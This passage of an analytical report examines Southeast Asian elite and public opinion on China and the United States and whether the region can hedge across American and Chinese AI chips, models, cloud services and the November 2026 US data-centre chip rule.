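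Respondents were cautious about small groupings of countries, such as BRICS and the Minerals Security Partnership. A third wanted ASEAN to strengthen its own appeal and discourage members from joining other groupings, and 29.4 percent wanted members to be careful about groupings that could weaken ASEAN. Only 15.4 percent said members should be free to join whatever suited their interests. Support for discouraging members from joining was highest among Indonesians, at 44.5 percent. Indonesia had become a full member of BRICS the year before, and its government signed the WAICO agreement five months after the survey closed. Either the government does not share these respondents' views or it does not think such memberships weaken ASEAN.

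### Elites and citizens

Martinus has pointed out that the survey's respondents may not think like their fellow citizens. In November 2022 she told Asia Times that elites definitely valued America's contribution to development, peace and stability, although America's commitment varied with who was in the White House. In 2023, in Fulcrum's *Elites vs Citizens*, she compared the survey with polls of the public in Singapore and Indonesia.

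Elites and the public differed over China in both Singapore and Indonesia, but in opposite directions. Singapore's elites had little trust in China's leadership, while ordinary Singaporeans viewed China favourably in the Pew Research Center's 2021 poll. In Pew's 2022 poll, Singapore was one of three countries out of 19 with a favourable view of both China and Xi Jinping. Indonesia's elites had warmed to China over three years, while the public was warier of it than a decade earlier.

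For the Indonesian public, Martinus relied on polling by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. It surveyed 3,000 adults in late 2021 through a random door-to-door sample, as the Lowy Institute's *About the Poll* explains. The results appear in the Lowy Institute's *Global powers and leaders*:

- 42 percent trusted China to act responsibly in the world, down 18 points since 2011.
- 56 percent trusted the United States, down 16 points.
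- 49 percent saw China as a threat over the next ten years, up 10 points, while 43 percent said this of the United States, down 6 points.

In addition, 60 percent wanted Indonesia to join other countries in limiting China's influence, as Radio Free Asia reported.

Martinus attributes the differences to interests and information. Elites think about long-term strategy and have better access to analysis, while citizens attend more to immediate economic and social concerns. Most Singaporeans are ethnic Chinese and may feel some cultural connection with China. Indonesians worry about Chinese investments, mining and workers who might take local jobs. All of this is plausible, but it requires economic contact to make one public friendlier and the other more suspicious, so economic contact does not explain much without the local details.

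Martinus warns that the surveys differ in purpose, sampling and timing. These differences matter for the Indonesian comparison because the elite trend covers three years, while the public trend connects two points ten years apart. Public opinion of China could have fallen early in that decade and been recovering when elites warmed to the country.

More recent polling suggests that both gaps have narrowed. Pew Research Center's *China's image in the Asia-Pacific region* (2026) found that Indonesians now tend to have confidence in Xi, whereas only about a third did in the 2021 Lowy poll. About a tenth of Indonesians or fewer name China as their country's top threat. Singapore's elites have moved towards the favourable view that the public already held in 2021. The clear exception to the warming is the Philippines, where 76 percent of people name China as the top threat.

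The Lowy poll also shows how much support for neutrality a forced choice can hide. According to the Lowy Institute's *United States–China*, 84 percent of respondents said Indonesia should stay neutral if the United States and China came into conflict, while 4 percent wanted it to support the United States and 1 percent China. The question concerned a conflict and the respondents were ordinary citizens, so these figures do not contradict the 80.1 percent of Indonesian elites who picked China when forced to choose in 2026.

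### What the answers can say about AI

None of the 43 main questions in the 2026 survey is about AI. The closest question is about ASEAN's Digital Economy Framework Agreement, a planned set of common rules for digital trade. Of the respondents, 44.8 percent expected it to contribute significantly to digital skills and trade, up from 37.3 percent in 2025. A further 21.0 percent thought that differences in national standards and capabilities would limit its effect. These answers give some indication of confidence in ASEAN's rules, but they don't show whose AI people would use.

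General trust in a state is different from trust in its AI. A ministry might distrust Beijing but run a Chinese open-weight model, or trust Washington but hesitate to depend on American chips. The survey's 2020 answers on 5G suppliers showed a similar gap between trust in a state and trust in its technology. The European Union and Japan, which respondents now prefer as partners for hedging, supply much less of the region's AI technology than the United States and China do.

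The survey would be more useful if the researchers asked officials about specific purchases, for example whether they would store health records with Amazon, Alibaba or a local company, and how much more they would pay for a second supplier.

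## Whether Southeast Asia can keep its options open on AI

In May 2026 Lin and Martinus published their own interpretation of that year's survey, *Southeast Asia: Not Choosing Sides but Options*. They argue that no single power can give the region prosperity, security and dependable rules at once. Respondents worry about both China and the United States, but the region needs China for trade and supply chains and the United States for security, technology and investment.

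Lin and Martinus therefore want the region to have more partners. Japan and the European Union can't replace American security or Chinese trade, but they have credibility on rules and put less strategic pressure on smaller states. Lin and Martinus also discuss "variable geometry", an idea of the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, in which countries cooperate in different groups on different issues. Each of these plurilateral groups has a limited number of willing states and deals with one issue. Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, New Zealand and Switzerland, for example, co-founded a partnership on open trade, and ASEAN countries work with Japan and Australia on cutting emissions. Lin and Martinus think such groups can move faster than large institutions and look less like taking sides. They want the groups to complement ASEAN.

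This works well for trade, because four small economies can open their markets to one another without asking anyone else, but they can't supply one another with Nvidia's chips. Lin and Martinus concede a lot about AI when they list technology among the things the region needs from the United States.

### What the Hiroshima AI Process can do

The article's only AI example, the Hiroshima AI Process, includes several developing countries. The G7 group of rich democracies began it in 2023 under Japan's chairmanship, and agreed that year on guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Under the code, developers should test their systems for risks before and after release, publish what the systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, and help people recognise AI-generated content. Japan launched a wider group of supporting countries in 2024,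 and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has since begun publishing companies' own accounts of how they follow the code.

All of this is voluntary. A small state can use the code as a list of questions to put to a supplier, whether American or Chinese, so a ministry with few specialists doesn't have to write its own. But the process has no computing capacity to share, and it can't make a developer sell to anyone.

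In Fulcrum's *ASEAN in 2026*, Martinus and her colleague Indira Zahra Aridati call ASEAN "indispensable, but increasingly insufficient". Survey respondents trust it more than any single power to uphold a rules-based order, but about a third consider it slow and ineffective, and nearly as many fear that it could become an arena for the major powers. Martinus and Aridati blame decision-making by consensus, the yearly change of chair and limited institutions. They want faster responses and more cohesion, and they give some credit to a task force that ASEAN set up in 2025 to coordinate its response to American tariffs. The article does not discuss AI, but the weaknesses it describes help explain why Martinus looks to smaller groups.

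### Four other views of hedging

John Lee of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, is more pessimistic about what hedging can achieve. In *China's Plan to Win the AI Race in Southeast Asia*, he argues that the United States is trying to build the best AI while China is trying to get its AI used. Most governments in the region fear missing the AI boom more than they fear depending on a supplier. Chinese companies offer them AI that is cheaper, good enough and available now, often together with data centres, training and state-backed loans. In Indonesia, the internet company Indonet resells Alibaba's cloud services and builds them into its own products, so its growth is tied to Alibaba's. A government that accepts the best offer each time could end up on one side without deciding to.

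Google, which competes with Alibaba for cloud customers in the region, sponsored Lee's research. His argument is still useful because it explains why the countries with the least money and expertise, such as Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, have little ability to hedge. He is less convincing on how the dependence works. He counts open models among the things that bind users to China, although users can stop using an open model more easily than they can leave a cloud contract. His investment figures for 2010 to 2021 are also inconclusive, because American investors made more AI-related deals but Chinese investors put in more money.

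Ryan Hass of the Brookings Institution, who worked on China at the US National Security Council from 2013 to 2017, is closer to Martinus. In Fulcrum's *US-China AI Competition*, published in 2025, Hass urges the region to keep a balance and avoid splitting into separate American and Chinese technology ecosystems. He says governments should choose technology regardless of ideology and warn both powers that capricious decisions will discourage long-term investment. Hass correctly expected Washington to step up enforcement of chip controls in Southeast Asia. He also expected that too much pressure could push countries towards Chinese AI, which is plausible for models but much less so for chips. Chinese companies have been renting American chips in Malaysia, which they would be unlikely to do if they could get enough good ones at home.

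In The Straits Times' *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* (2026), Zenobia Chan is less interested in which country's model is best than in whether people can afford a model, whether it works in Khmer or Thai, whether a foreign government could cut it off, and how hard it would be to change supplier. On this view, dependence becomes a vulnerability when a buyer can't replace a supplier quickly, affordably and without serious disruption. Whether a buyer can do so is a better test of diversification than the number of suppliers. A ministry with one American and one Chinese supplier has gained little if they run different services and neither could take over from the other.

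Wong, Babic and Ilovski (2026) take the most optimistic of these views in *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI*. They think members can use both ecosystems "to a surprising degree", provided they build up their own skills, power supply and infrastructure. Singapore offers trusted regulation, Indonesia land and potential power generation, and Malaysia a large chip-packaging industry. They accept that Cambodia and Laos need basic capacity more than a hedging strategy.

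### Mixing American and Chinese layers

Some countries already mix American and Chinese technology. AI Singapore, for example, built its regional model on Alibaba's Qwen. But some layers of the technology are harder to replace than others. A developer who has downloaded Qwen can switch to another open model after some testing and retraining. Moving a hospital's records and software from one cloud to another may take months or longer. Nvidia's data centre processors currently have no comparable Chinese substitute, and the US government decides who may buy more of them.

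Washington can also restrict models when their developer keeps them on its own servers. Wong and colleagues report that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to limit its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to US nationals. The department later lifted the order. While it applied, good relations with Washington would not have helped a foreign customer, but a Chinese open model already on the customer's own computers would have kept running. This is a strong practical argument for Martinus's preference for several suppliers, although a second model only helps an organisation that has prepared it in advance.

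In November the Commerce Department issued a rule that makes some mixtures harder. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes two main requirements:

- Suppliers need a licence for a data centre anywhere in the world if it provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or certain other countries.
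- Exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the rule describes as having an unusually high risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports.

The threshold for serving Chinese companies is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s, or fewer newer chips, would reach the threshold. That number of chips is small for an AI data centre. A campus planned for the Indonesian island of Batam is due to run 170,000 Nvidia processors from early 2027.

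The rule concerns the customer's nationality and does not ban Chinese models. A Malaysian ministry could apparently still run a downloaded copy of Qwen on American chips in a Malaysian data centre. If the ministry instead rented Qwen from Alibaba, and Alibaba rented the American chips, the data centre would be serving a Chinese company and might need a licence. Southeast Asian users can therefore use Chinese models more freely than Chinese cloud services that run on American chips.

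The exemption for American companies also gives Microsoft, Google and Amazon an advantage over local competitors. Wong and colleagues present the Batam campus as a sign that Indonesia can court several partners. Firmus Technologies, which will operate the campus, is Australian, and DayOne, which is co-developing it, is based in Singapore, so neither seems to qualify for the exemption. Indonesia has diversified the companies involved, but they all need chips from the same country.

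### Malaysia's neutrality and its data centres

Malaysia has gained more than most from dealing with both sides, and now has more to lose. Its government says it is neutral, and according to Wong and colleagues, a former trade minister said that neutrality included access to chips from both Nvidia and Huawei. But in May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI processors could breach American export rules.

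Neutrality was also good for business. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test*, describes the region as a meeting place for American computing and Chinese demand. Chinese companies have been unable to buy the most advanced American chips directly since 2022, so some have leased computing power from data centres in countries where the chips were legal. Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, became the main hub. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 percent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa (2026), in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*.

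Malaysia has approved 117 data centre projects with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. That is around five times the data-centre capacity installed in all of Southeast Asia by 2025, so most of the approved capacity has probably not been built yet. The chip rule will affect planned data centres at least as much as those already operating.

Two days after the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centre operators should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He said Malaysia would ask Washington to clarify the rules on licensing and on serving third parties, and that it had yet to receive evidence that tenants had re-exported chips illegally. The government was already considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of powerful chips, according to a South Korean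 report by 박 (2026), *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*.

On 24 November the United States added Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and six related entities to its trade blacklist over suspicions that they diverted Nvidia chips. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. Malaysia's trade ministry then had the country's investment agency tell data centre operators not to host the seven, lease them space or provide them with services. Malaysia's government, which calls itself neutral, was helping to apply an American blacklist on its own territory. It had good reasons to do so, because no operator in Johor can replace Nvidia as a supplier and few lenders would finance an operator that risked losing its supply of chips.

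Estimates of the damage vary, and the evidence is still anecdotal. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not pulled out. Projects that depend heavily on Chinese customers could struggle to raise money. An unnamed source in Shanghai, who once managed a Malaysian data centre project, thought up to half of the future capacity signed for in Southeast Asia might never be built. Centres with a wider range of customers should be less affected, partly because the rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

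The November rule will probably hurt Malaysia more as a landlord than as a user of AI. If Chinese tenants leave, Malaysia will lose rent, construction work and perhaps some tax revenue, but its hospitals, banks and universities can still rent American computing power and download Chinese models. Martinus's argument is mostly about this access, which the rule damages less.

### Penalties for working with both powers

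American officials have sent mixed signals about countries that join both Pax Silica and WAICO. In January 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, said he was not interested in a "purity test" for its members. Later that year, according to Wong and colleagues, Reuters saw a draft letter warning Pax Silica partners that a country that joins every group really belongs to none. The State Department would not discuss the draft, and it is unclear whether anyone sent it. Kazakhstan, which appears on both membership lists, would be an obvious recipient. In Southeast Asia the warning would matter most to Singapore and the Philippines, the region's only Pax Silica members.

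So far, Washington's restrictions have not depended on which group a country has joined. Singapore joined Pax Silica at the start and is still on the list of countries that need chip licences. Indonesia, a founding member of WAICO, is on the list, while Laos, another founder, is not. Washington appears to have selected places where it thinks chips leak to China. A country whose hedging brings in Chinese customers for American chips therefore risks restrictions, whatever agreements it has signed.

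The pressure could still increase. Stan reports that the rule lists import restrictions and further licence requirements among the possible penalties for countries that tolerate evasion. Members of Congress want to add more export controls to the annual defence bill. American policy also changes quickly, and the new licences came only eighteen months after the administration dropped the Biden-era limits.

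There is less evidence that Beijing would punish a country for using American AI. Lee worries that China could later use its market position to impose standards, but he gives no case of China penalising a Southeast Asian government for buying American chips or models. China has had a good reason to tolerate countries using both American and Chinese technology, since its own companies were among the customers for those American chips, but that reason becomes weaker if its companies lose access to them.

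The four ASEAN members on the licence list could ask Washington for common terms, such as a single procedure for checking customers. Lin and Martinus favour plurilateral arrangements of this sort, and this one would not need the consent of all eleven members. But Singapore might prefer to negotiate alone, because it already works closely with American investigators and may hope for better treatment.

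### What middle powers can supply

ASEAN's summit in Manila, from 15 to 17 November 2026, illustrates what middle powers currently offer. Carney attended as a guest. On the last day Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, announced a partnership with ASEAN on AI safety and security, according to *ASEAN* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Việt Nam. IANS's *India, ASEAN commit to ethical use of AI in disaster management* (2026) reported that India and ASEAN committed to using AI responsibly in disaster management, including for early warning and coordinating responses. Both are the kind of cooperation that Lin and Martinus describe, which mainly provides rules, expertise and training.

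ASEAN ministers signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement on 14 November, and the ASEAN Secretariat expects it to take effect in early 2027, according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines* (2026). Common rules for digital trade could make it easier for smaller providers to serve several countries, which would give buyers more choice. But the agreement took years to negotiate, and the American chip rule appeared on the second day of the summit. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days after the rule takes effect to obtain a licence.

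Neither power's offer dominated the meeting. President Trump arrived on 17 November to demonstrate American commitment with "warm words and effusive praise" (See, *Trump wants to make a pitch for the US in ASEAN*, 2026). Demonstrators outside called for an end to Pax Silica (CNA, *Trump meets regional allies in Manila ahead of China visit*, 2026). Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, who took over the chair for 2027, said that Southeast Asia should remain a region "where all countries can engage and cooperate" (Xinhua, *49th ASEAN Summit concludes in Philippines*, 2026).

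Middle powers supply some hardware and models. Hass points out that many parts of the American technology stack come from Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. But those parts usually reach Southeast Asia inside an American company's product and under American export rules. Firmus, an Australian company, can run a large data centre, but it can't replace the Nvidia chips inside. Models are more promising, because companies such as Mistral in France publish open-weight models that a government could keep as a third option beside American and Chinese ones.

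Lee reports a common view in the region that Japan, South Korea, India and Australia can influence some of what the two powers do but can't change the course of their rivalry. Lin and Martinus might not disagree, since they expect middle powers to build capacity and keep some rules working. That help could be quite valuable on AI. Malaysia needs 50,000 engineers and produces about 5,000 engineering graduates a year, according to Wong and colleagues. Japan or the European Union could help train more engineers without needing an American chip licence, and a ministry with its own engineers would find it much easier to change suppliers.
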